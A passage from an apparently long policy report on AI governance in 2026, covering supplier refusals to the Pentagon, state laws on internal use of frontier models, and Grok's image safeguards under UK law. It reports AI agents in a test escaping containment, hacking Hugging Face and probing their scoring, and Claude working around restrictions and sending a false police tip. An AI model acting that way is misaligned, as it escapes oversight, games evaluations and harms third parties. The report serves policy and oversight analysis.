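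Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. It relied on its own business records and did not read the customer's content, so journalists' sources had revealed a use that its ordinary checks had missed. The withdrawal was also limited, since Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

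The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud service. These reports do not establish where the data ended up or whether the unit rebuilt the same AI tools there.

### Does refusal only move the work?

A common objection to refusing a customer is that the customer will just go to a less careful supplier. The Israeli case supports this for storage. The customer kept the data and apparently had another supplier in mind, and recordings are fairly easy to copy to a different cloud. However, the move came before Microsoft's refusal, so press exposure seems to have caused it.

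The Pentagon case is less clear because the prohibited uses may not have moved with the contract. The record in San Francisco does not show that the Pentagon had used Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. If the Pentagon had no immediate plan to do so, Anthropic's refusal stopped no existing activity, and a leakage rate cannot be calculated. Anthropic was probably willing to do much of the work that moved to other suppliers.

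Whether the prohibited uses later became possible depends on OpenAI's contract. If OpenAI enforces the limits it announced, the Pentagon has changed supplier without gaining much freedom on surveillance. If "all lawful purposes" overrides those limits when they conflict, the refusal may have moved the risk to OpenAI's models. The FDA contractor's switch is different because it resulted from the government's punishment of Anthropic, not from Anthropic's limits on military use.

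Refusal can still cause delay. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new Claude model before use, and Anthropic's security clearance for classified work took 18 months. A rival that already has clearance can avoid most of that wait, so the delay is longest when few suppliers have clearance.

It also imposes costs, though many fall on third parties. Trade associations told Lin that contractors had to rebuild products that contained Claude, and that the measures had frozen partnerships. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Other suppliers will consider those figures before refusing a government customer's request.

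The precedent is mixed. OpenAI obtained stated limits on the same two subjects within hours of the break with Anthropic, which suggests that the refusal made those limits harder for the next supplier to ignore. But the appeals court's ruling allows the Pentagon to exclude a company over a contract term, and NSPM-11 directs other agencies to do something similar. A refusal has more effect when the product is hard to replace, as the NSA's continued use of Mythos suggests.

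### Who should set the limits

The government argues that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's board. A company can also rewrite its usage policy at any time, and its exceptions may be in contracts the public never sees. Amodei accepted part of the argument, stating that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

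The practical argument is also serious. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. A commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone. The appeals court likewise worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

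These points are a better reason to choose another supplier than to punish the first one. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a replacement, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its vendors. A supplier may also know better than the customer where its model fails. If a manufacturer warns that an engine is unsafe above a certain altitude, a general's authority to order the flight does not make the engine safer.

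The argument from democracy is strongest when elected officials have set a limit. An "all lawful uses" clause adds no protection where no law restricts a use, which was Anthropic's concern about surveillance. Congress could settle some of these questions for every supplier at once. For example, the Senate committee's proposed ban on using AI for decisions to launch nuclear weapons would apply no matter which company supplied the Pentagon's model.

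## AI companies' internal use of their own models

A supplier's usage policy limits what customers can do with a model but doesn't bind the supplier, which can run the model on its own terms for months before any customer sees it. Laws on frontier AI have begun to cover this internal use, but many of their detailed duties still apply only once a model is released.

### How internal use differs from release

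Companies accept more risk in-house because the users are employees. An internal model has fewer safeguards and may also read the company's private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, as Kwon and Casper describe. Some employees can also rewrite its standing instructions, so a careless or malicious employee could redirect it in ways no customer could.

Outsiders are also less likely to notice faults in a model that stays in-house. When a released model has faults, users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Without these signals, officials depend on what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans before testing begins.

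Internal use can still affect the public. Elon Musk wrote in 2025 that Grok would read every post and watch every video on X, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. Faults in an internal model could also pass into later products through the code it writes. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code.

### The state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). All three cover developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties on internal use apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their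 affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

| Clause | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Meaning of "deploy" | Giving a third party access, unless mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Same as California | Same, with research added to the exceptions |
| Public safety framework | Must cover risks from internal use | Must cover them "in detail" | Same as California |
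| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the regulator accepts | Same as New York |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one occurred | Same as New York |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
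| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

A company "deploys" a model only when it gives a third party access, so it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it uses only internally. A large developer must still publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also send officials confidential summaries of its assessments of those risks. In all three laws, "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

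The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. None of the laws defines "extensively". A company could measure it by the number of staff who use the model, the hours they use it or the importance of the work, and the result might depend on which measure it chose. The ambiguity affects only part of the law, because the duty to send summaries does not depend on extensive use.

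New York is best placed to settle what counts as extensive use. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that the RAISE Act gives regulators power to make rules, whereas SB 53 relies on recommendations for updating its definitions. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but they concern the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, not extensive use. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

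The revenue threshold creates a clearer gap. A company that raises billions from investors, trains a frontier model and sells nothing is not a large developer unless it belongs to a group with enough revenue. It would have to report critical safety incidents but would not have to produce a framework or summaries, even if it used the model for all its research. The threshold is therefore most likely to miss companies that use their models only internally. New York's earlier test, which counted spending on training, could have covered such a company.

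### The EU AI Act and the federal bill

The EU AI Act has no separate chapter on internal use, so its coverage depends on how several provisions fit together.

| Provision | Effect on internal use |
|---|---|
| Article 3(11) | A company that supplies a system for its own use in the EU puts it into service, which brings the system under the Act |
| Article 2(6) | Exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development |
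| Article 2(8) | Exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service |
| Recital 97 | Treats a company's own model as on the market once the company builds it into a system and puts that into service, except for inessential internal processes that do not affect people's rights |
| Code of practice | Signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, but file a detailed report only when they place the model on the market |

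Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most internal models that do operational work, because companies usually turn them into systems by connecting them to tools and data. They also think the exemption for scientific research does not cover a model that speeds up commercial development. Recital 97's exception might cover a model that only books meeting rooms, but it is unlikely to cover one that writes most of a company's code, because the company's products depend on that code.

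Location is harder to resolve, because Article 3(11) refers to own use in the EU. If a Californian company runs an unreleased model on servers in the United States for staff there, it has not obviously put the model into service in the EU. The case for coverage would be much stronger if engineers in the company's Dublin office used the model.

Companies can sign the code of practice to show they comply with the Act's duties on general-purpose models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories set their own risk tiers. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could therefore treat its own offices as a lower-risk setting and apply lighter safeguards there.

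The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require every covered developer to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, whether or not it releases a model. But since the bill's ban on deployment does not cover models used only in-house, Kwon and Casper think a company could ignore the programme for years, until a whistleblower or an eventual release exposed its non-compliance.

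### Three gaps, tested against the current texts

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps: unclear scope, fixed assessment dates for models that keep changing, and officials' lack of independent information. New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster reports that Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July.

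The newer texts leave the scope unclear. Illinois copied the word "extensively" from California without defining it, and neither state distinguished testing a model from using it internally.

The gap left by fixed assessment dates is somewhat wider than Kwon and Casper describe. In all three state laws, the developer's own criteria for a "substantially modified" model determine when it must publish a new transparency report. Kwon and Casper treat these criteria as a second check between quarterly reports, but a transparency report is required only on release, so an in-house model can change completely without triggering one. California developers can also replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one by telling the state in writing, whereas in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to the change.

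From January 2027, large developers must file a statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, so both states will know which companies to ask. The statement covers a company's ownership and contacts, not its models. Illinois and California also protect employees who report concerns about these risks, but New York's law does not.

Illinois goes further by requiring audits. Kwon and Casper objected that nobody independent could check what companies tell regulators about internal use. From 2028, an auditor with access to all the material reasonably needed will check compliance with the whole section of SB 315 that contains the framework and the internal-use summaries. The auditor has to judge whether the company followed the required process, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

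The summaries have a similar weakness. They cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Gluck notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act explicitly requires particular tests. A developer that does few tests will therefore have little to summarise. All three states also exempt the summaries from public records laws, so the public will see even less.

### A model that changes every day

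Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and then adjusts it every day through February. By March the model may be substantially different, although the company considered each change too small to report and may not have broken any rule.

Suppose the model completes 40 per cent of a set of difficult engineering tasks at its January assessment. Each working day, engineers train it further on the company's code, and its success rate rises by 1 per cent of the previous day's figure. The company's policy requires a new assessment after any change that raises the rate by at least 5 per cent. After 60 working days, or about three months, the success rate is 40 × 1.01⁶⁰, or about 73 per cent. Each change is well below the 5 per cent threshold, so the company never reassesses the model.

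The result depends on which version the company uses as its baseline. If it compares each version with the last one it assessed, the increase passes 5 per cent on the fifth working day, because 1.01⁵ is about 1.051. If it compares each version with the previous day's, the policy never applies. An auditor should therefore check the baseline as well as the percentage. Real models improve less evenly, but the same problem arises whenever a company judges many small changes separately.

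Suppose that in the sixth week the company also lets the model change the servers that run its products. None of the state laws would require a report before the next summary. The EU's code lists access to additional tools as a possible reason to update a model's risk report, but the company decides whether the change is material, and it needs that report only for a model on the market. An Illinois auditor might later confirm that the company had followed its policy exactly, even though the policy used a poorly chosen baseline.

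### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of experimental models when agents running on them reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

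Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force at the time. It required OpenAI to have a framework that covered internal use, follow it, and send its summaries to California. OpenAI did not have to produce a transparency report on experimental versions that it had not given to a third party. It is uncertain whether the test counted as "internal use", because SB 53 does not define the term and Kwon and Casper treat development as a separate stage. The framework's general duties applied either way, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from development.

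OpenAI also had to report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds.

| Kind of incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No sign of harm on the scale in the definition |
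| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly, depending on how the agents behaved towards OpenAI |

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. The law's entry on deception might apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not hold. But someone would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

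New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their 72-hour deadlines would probably make no difference if a similar attack happened in 2027. This clause is worth checking in the statutes, because Gluck's chart lists loss of property among the results of a reportable loss of control. That wording would make such an attack easier to cover, but the enacted laws do not contain it. Hugging Face could have used SB 53's public reporting channel, but the state does not have to review reports from the public.

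The EU's code covers more, because signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. But OpenAI could argue that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempted a test of an unreleased model. The EU's AI Office also had no power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after the attack.

### California's lawsuit

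California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither law depends on whether a company has released a model, so both may partly substitute for SB 53 where its definitions are too narrow. They protect less well than a duty to prevent harm, because the state has to prove its case in court, usually after something has gone wrong.

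The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the test environment. Finally, the state accuses the company of misleading the public about its controls and failing to follow its internal policies.

That last allegation could also matter under SB 53. If the policies are part of OpenAI's published framework, breaking them violates the law and can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For any company large enough to be required to publish a framework, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

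According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report any case that hurt nobody, unless it met the test for deception. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If so, officials may struggle to get information even when they know which company to ask, and registration cannot solve that problem. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

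### Unintended actions at Anthropic

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had already released, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Rules on internal testing are therefore still needed after a model is released, since a company can keep experimenting on it with different permissions.

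Anthropic had the same general duties under SB 53 as OpenAI, but its cases look even less like critical safety incidents. The tip caused no known injury and ended up as spam. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models. If its training took no more than 10²⁶ operations, it is not a frontier model, and SB 53 would only encourage Anthropic to report an incident involving it.

Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A shorter legal deadline would not by itself prevent such delays, because California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident and New York's 72-hour deadline starts when it has reason to believe one occurred. In October METR reported weaknesses in both companies' monitoring of their models.

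### Changes at both companies

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that frontier training now runs with no live internet access. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The first review comes at the start of internal use, whereas SB 53 lets each developer decide when use has become "extensive".

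The companies made these changes voluntarily, but SB 53 requires a large developer to follow any measure it writes into its framework. The developer can change the framework later, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason. An auditor should therefore check whether the new measures appear in the framework or only in a blog post. The White House Accord, which both companies signed, also covers controls during training but has no penalties.

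In August, OpenAI also asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, links the request to the Hugging Face attack. If an amendment left the definition of a critical safety incident unchanged, a similar attack would probably still not be reportable.

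### The case for lighter rules on research

Engineers may try dozens of versions of a model in a week and discard most of them. If each trial needed the paperwork of a release, companies would run fewer trials, including fewer safety tests. Researchers also sometimes have good reason to remove safeguards, since they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. Detailed reports on unreleased models could also leak to competitors through security breaches or public records laws, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge.

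Lawmakers have already made some allowance for this. The RAISE Act exempts academic research at accredited New York universities, and all three states limit which officials can read the internal-use summaries. Kwon and Casper argue that secrecy need not prevent inspection, since banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators handle confidential material.

A broad research exemption makes most sense if the risks stay in the laboratory until release. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that they may spread earlier when a model can act on computer networks. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what a system does instead of whether the company calls it research. Duties could apply once the company relies on the system's work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. Officials would still depend largely on the company's description of those facts.

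Another option is to require little paperwork for experiments in a closed environment and apply full duties once a model can reach outside systems. That would spare most routine research the full duties. But OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in a closed environment, so the rule would work only if someone independent tested the containment.

### Whether companies delay release to avoid duties

Kwon and Casper document no case of a company delaying a release to avoid legal duties, and the 2026 incidents are not evidence of one either. Both companies were running internal evaluations, which developers have reason to do with or without a law, and one of the models was already on sale.

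The state laws give large developers little reason to delay releasing a model. Developers must provide the framework, the summaries and the incident reports whether or not they release it. Release adds only a transparency report, which they can include in the system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. The incentive to delay is probably stronger in the EU, where placing a model on the market triggers the code's requirement for a detailed report.

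A company may also hold back a model because it is expensive to run, safety tests went badly, or the company wants to keep its best research tool from competitors. A long gap between training and release is therefore weak evidence of avoidance. Internal messages that gave a particular legal duty as the reason for the delay would be much stronger evidence.

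## The same model in different products: apps, websites and developer access

People can usually reach a released model through several access points. These often have different safeguards, and a law or a company's promise may cover only some of them. xAI's chatbot Grok is the best-documented example, because reporters and researchers tested several access points within days of each new restriction.

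### Grok's image restrictions in January 2026

People could get images from Grok in four main ways. On the social network X, they could write to Grok's account, which replied in public, or open a private chat in the Grok tab. Outside X, they could use the standalone Grok app or the website Grok.com, which offered an image and video generator called Grok Imagine.

From late December 2025, users sent the reply account large numbers of requests to undress people in real photos. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate separately estimated that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026). The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analysed about 20,000 of the account's images from the last week of December and found that around half showed people in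 "minimal attire". About 2 per cent appeared to be minors (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026).

On the night of 8 January, US time, X imposed its first restriction, limiting the reply account's image features to paying subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the next day that the standalone app still generated pictures for people without a subscription. NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction* reported that free users could also edit images elsewhere within X and then post them, so they could still reach the same public audience.

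On 14 January X announced two more measures. It stopped all users, including subscribers, from using the reply account to edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also introduced a geoblock on generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing. The geoblock was to cover both the reply account and "Grok in X", but only for users in places where such images are illegal. Matthews (2026) noted in the Washington Times that the announcement did not mention the standalone site.

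| Access point | 8 January: subscribers only | 14 January: no editing of real people into revealing clothing | 14 January: geoblock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply account on X | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Grok tab in X | Not covered | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Standalone app | Not covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Grok.com | Not covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### What the tests found

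AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of the reply account's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. X made its second announcement on the 14th, so the subscription limit or an earlier, unannounced safeguard probably caused most of the fall.

AI Forensics found that Grok.com and the standalone app could still produce far more explicit images than Grok on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding Grok Imagine pictures of people who appeared to be minors, which it reported to French regulators. PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* also reported that the geoblock had not stopped Grok Imagine from making explicit images.

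The day after the announcement, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Says It Will Sort of Crack Down* reported that a free account could still open the image generator through the Grok tab on X's website and mobile app. The geoblock applied in the UK, but TechSpot (2026) cited tests by The Verge in which free accounts there could still use X's apps and websites to undress real women. X had said the geoblock covered Grok in X, so this was a failed safeguard, which calls for a better filter. X's promise did not cover the standalone site, and closing that scope gap calls for a wider commitment.

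In a larger test, nine Reuters reporters uploaded photos of themselves in ordinary clothes and asked the Grok chatbot for sexualised versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, according to dev.ua's summary, *Despite Musk's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*. In 31 cases the reporters had warned that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to humiliate the person. When Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) on 3 February, Grok's public account was no longer producing "the same flood" of such images, according to the version in the Irish Examiner.

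Whether the safeguards worked could depend on the person in the photo as well as the access point. A male reporter at The Verge found that the app, the Grok tab and the website would all undress him in photos for free, and the website did not require an account. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) suggested that the new safeguards might work better for women, so a tester who used only photos of women could have missed the problem.

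Months later, Wired reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine content on Grok.com. Dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some showing people who had not consented, according to Social Media Today.

These tests used different photos and requests, so they can't rank the four access points precisely, but they consistently show that the public reply account became stricter than Grok.com. Restricting that account first made some sense, because a public reply humiliates its target at once and can spread quickly. But anyone can make an image privately, download it and post it elsewhere. The tests can't show how many users moved from X to Grok.com, because nobody published counts of Grok.com's images before and after the restrictions.

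### Three tests in the UK Online Safety Act

British law made a similar distinction. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation into it a week later. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates types of online service, and chatbots are not one of them. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) sets out three tests that decide whether the Act covers a chatbot:

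1. Can its users share content with other users? If so, it is a "user-to-user service", like a social network.
2. Does it search more than one website or database when it answers? If so, it is a "search service".
3. Can it generate pornographic content? If so, the provider must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from that content.

A chatbot that meets none of the tests is outside the Act. One that meets a test may still produce material the Act does not regulate, because each test brings only certain content into scope.

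| Test met | What the Act then covers | Images made by standalone Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing between users | Content that other users may encounter on the service | Outside, if they stay in one person's chat |
| Search | Content found in or through search results | Outside, if Grok makes them without searching |
| Pornography | Age checks | Covered, but only by the duty to keep children out |

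Ofcom could investigate X because Grok's public replies there reached other users. For the standalone Grok service, Ofcom was considering only whether to investigate xAI's age checks. Those checks can keep a child from seeing a sexualised image, but they don't protect the person shown in it.

In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, Rei-Anderson (2026) argues that the Act covers even less than Ofcom has suggested. Ofcom wrote in 2024 that the Act regulates anything produced by a "user chatbot", which one user designs and others can talk to. Rei-Anderson doubts this because the illegal content duties cover only content that another user may encounter, and a private conversation with a bot probably does not qualify. The search test may also leave out searches that the chatbot decides to run, because "search results" must respond to a request "made by the user".

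An auditor therefore needs one entry for the service and another for its output. Both entries can change after a product update. If a provider switched off live search and sharing, its chatbot could fall outside the Act without any change to the model. There is no public evidence that any company has done this to avoid regulation, but release notes are worth checking for such changes.

Other laws gave people some protection. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, covering the development and deployment of Grok. It was already a crime to share intimate images of someone without consent or to possess sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones. On 6 February it also became a crime to create intimate images of adults without consent, or to ask for them. These offences apply mainly to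 the person who makes or shares the image. They do not require xAI to assess and reduce the risk in advance, which the Online Safety Act does require of X.

On 14 October 2026, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom had also found that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X, a problem X then fixed. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* says this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

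### Repairing the Act

On 16 February 2026 the government promised to close the chatbot gap quickly, as Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) describes. Its first step was to amend a crime bill already in Parliament, which became law on 29 April as the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Section 248 of the Act lets ministers bring chatbots under the online safety rules later through regulations, which Parliament must approve. This "only lays the groundwork", according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), and the Act did not itself bring any chatbot under the rules.

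The power can apply to a wide range of services. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if most of its content comes from people. That includes both the standalone Grok site and a furniture shop's website with a small chatbot. Ministers can therefore exempt some kinds of service or set thresholds. They can also cover foreign providers whose services have links with the UK.

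The new power can address only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or facilitate certain serious offences. It does not extend the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children from harmful but legal material to AI services. A chatbot that gave a 13-year-old legal but dangerous dieting advice could therefore remain outside the Act even after the change, unless another rule covered it.

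The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains why ministers asked for a power instead of writing the duties into the bill. They did not yet have enough evidence on which duties would work for chatbots, and did not want to wait for another suitable bill once they had that evidence. But the gap stays open until ministers use the power.

On 8 December 2026, the government opened a consultation on how to use it. The consultation is only about how to close the gap, and it proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). In its press release, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the culture department (DCMS) acknowledges that two chatbots with similar risks can currently have different protections. The consultation also covers image, video and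 audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess how likely their service is to produce illegal content and reduce that likelihood. Ofcom could fine those that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations in Parliament later that year. The gap will therefore last at least a year after the Grok case. Until the regulations take effect, an auditor should mark a chatbot that fails all three tests as "uncovered" and note that regulations are due. The next document due is a progress report, which ministers must give Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they lay draft regulations first.

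Rei-Anderson doubts that extending the Act will be enough, because the Act's main purpose is to limit the spread of content. For example, platforms must consider how quickly and widely illegal material might spread, which hardly applies to a private chat. The government has a partial answer, since the new power allows duties that need only be "similar" to the existing ones, and the proposed risk assessment covers what a service produces, not how far that content spreads.

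Two of Rei-Anderson's other objections are harder to answer. A strict duty could push providers to monitor private conversations. It could also burden sites that host models for download, such as Hugging Face, which would struggle to assess every model for illegal output. *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (The News International, 2026) reports that the government is considering targeted exemptions and that its proposal concerns "user-facing" services. If the regulations adopt that term, they might cover an app but not the company that supplies the app's model through an API.

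A separate part of the 2026 Act makes it an offence to make or supply tools made to generate child sexual abuse images or intimate images without consent. According to Osborne Clarke, the intimate-image offence covers programs, services and "information in electronic form". That wording might cover a downloadable model, which is not an internet service once someone runs it on their own computer.

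### Which safeguards reach a developer

A developer who builds on an API gets the model's safeguards, but may not get those the supplier built into its own app. Much of the app's protection consists of software and settings, including the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | Does an API developer get it? |
|---|---|---|
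| Refusals learned in training | In the model | Yes, if the API offers the same version |
| Supplier's monitoring for misuse | On the supplier's servers | Often, depending on the contract |
| System prompt | In the app | No, the developer writes a new one |
| Live web search | In the app or as an optional tool | Only if the developer adds it |
| Age checks | In the app's account system | No |
| Links to crisis lines or official voting sites | In the app | Not if they are part of the app's screen |

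The geoblock on Grok is a protection outside the model, because a model cannot tell which country a request comes from unless other software supplies that information. Such a safeguard is quick to add, but each product needs its own. Training the model takes longer and is less exact, but it affects every product that uses the model.

Contract terms such as Anthropic's usage policy can fill some of the gaps. But they can't add an age check to a developer's app, so someone has to confirm that the developer built one. An auditor should ask the supplier to list the safeguards that its own app has and the API lacks, and then ask the developer what replaces each one.

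### A test of election answers

The difference between an app and an API became part of a public dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that 14 per cent of their October answers were wrong or outdated, with rates of about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

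Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. This objection is plausible, since voting rules and polling places change, and a model without live search may repeat what was true when its training ended. An app can also direct voters to an official source.

The nonprofit replied that it had obtained similar results on the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate, and people using the website were also getting wrong answers. A firmer test would be to ask the same questions through both interfaces on the same day, record whether web search was on, and publish both error rates.

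The API results would still have been relevant even if Anthropic's objection had been right. A local newspaper could build a voting guide on Claude through the API, and its readers would get whatever safeguards the newspaper had added. Results from the bare API are a reasonable warning of what happens when a developer adds none, but they shouldn't be reported as results for the consumer app.

### The scope of Claude's constitution

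Some limits depend on the version of the model rather than on how people access it. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic uses it in training, so its effects should reach API customers as well as app users.

The constitution covers only general-access Claude models. Anthropic also trains some models for specialised purposes, and does not promise in the constitution that these will follow it in full. Government customers, for example, can have their own models and exceptions to the usage policy. A buyer should ask for the exact model name and whether the constitution applies to it, because the label "Powered by Claude" doesn't show either.

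General-access models can also behave differently from one product to another. The constitution lets developers adjust some of Claude's default behaviour within limits Anthropic sets, so a novelist's writing tool might permit violent scenes that a homework helper would refuse. An auditor who has tested one product still needs to test the other.

### California's companion-chatbot law

SB 243, a California law in force since January 2026, defines its scope mainly by what a chatbot can do and what people use it for. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. A general assistant could fit that definition even if its maker does not sell it as a companion.

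Operators of these chatbots must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring at-risk users to crisis services. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. The law as enacted in 2025 has three exclusions.

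| Excluded product | Condition | Same model, but not excluded |
|---|---|---|
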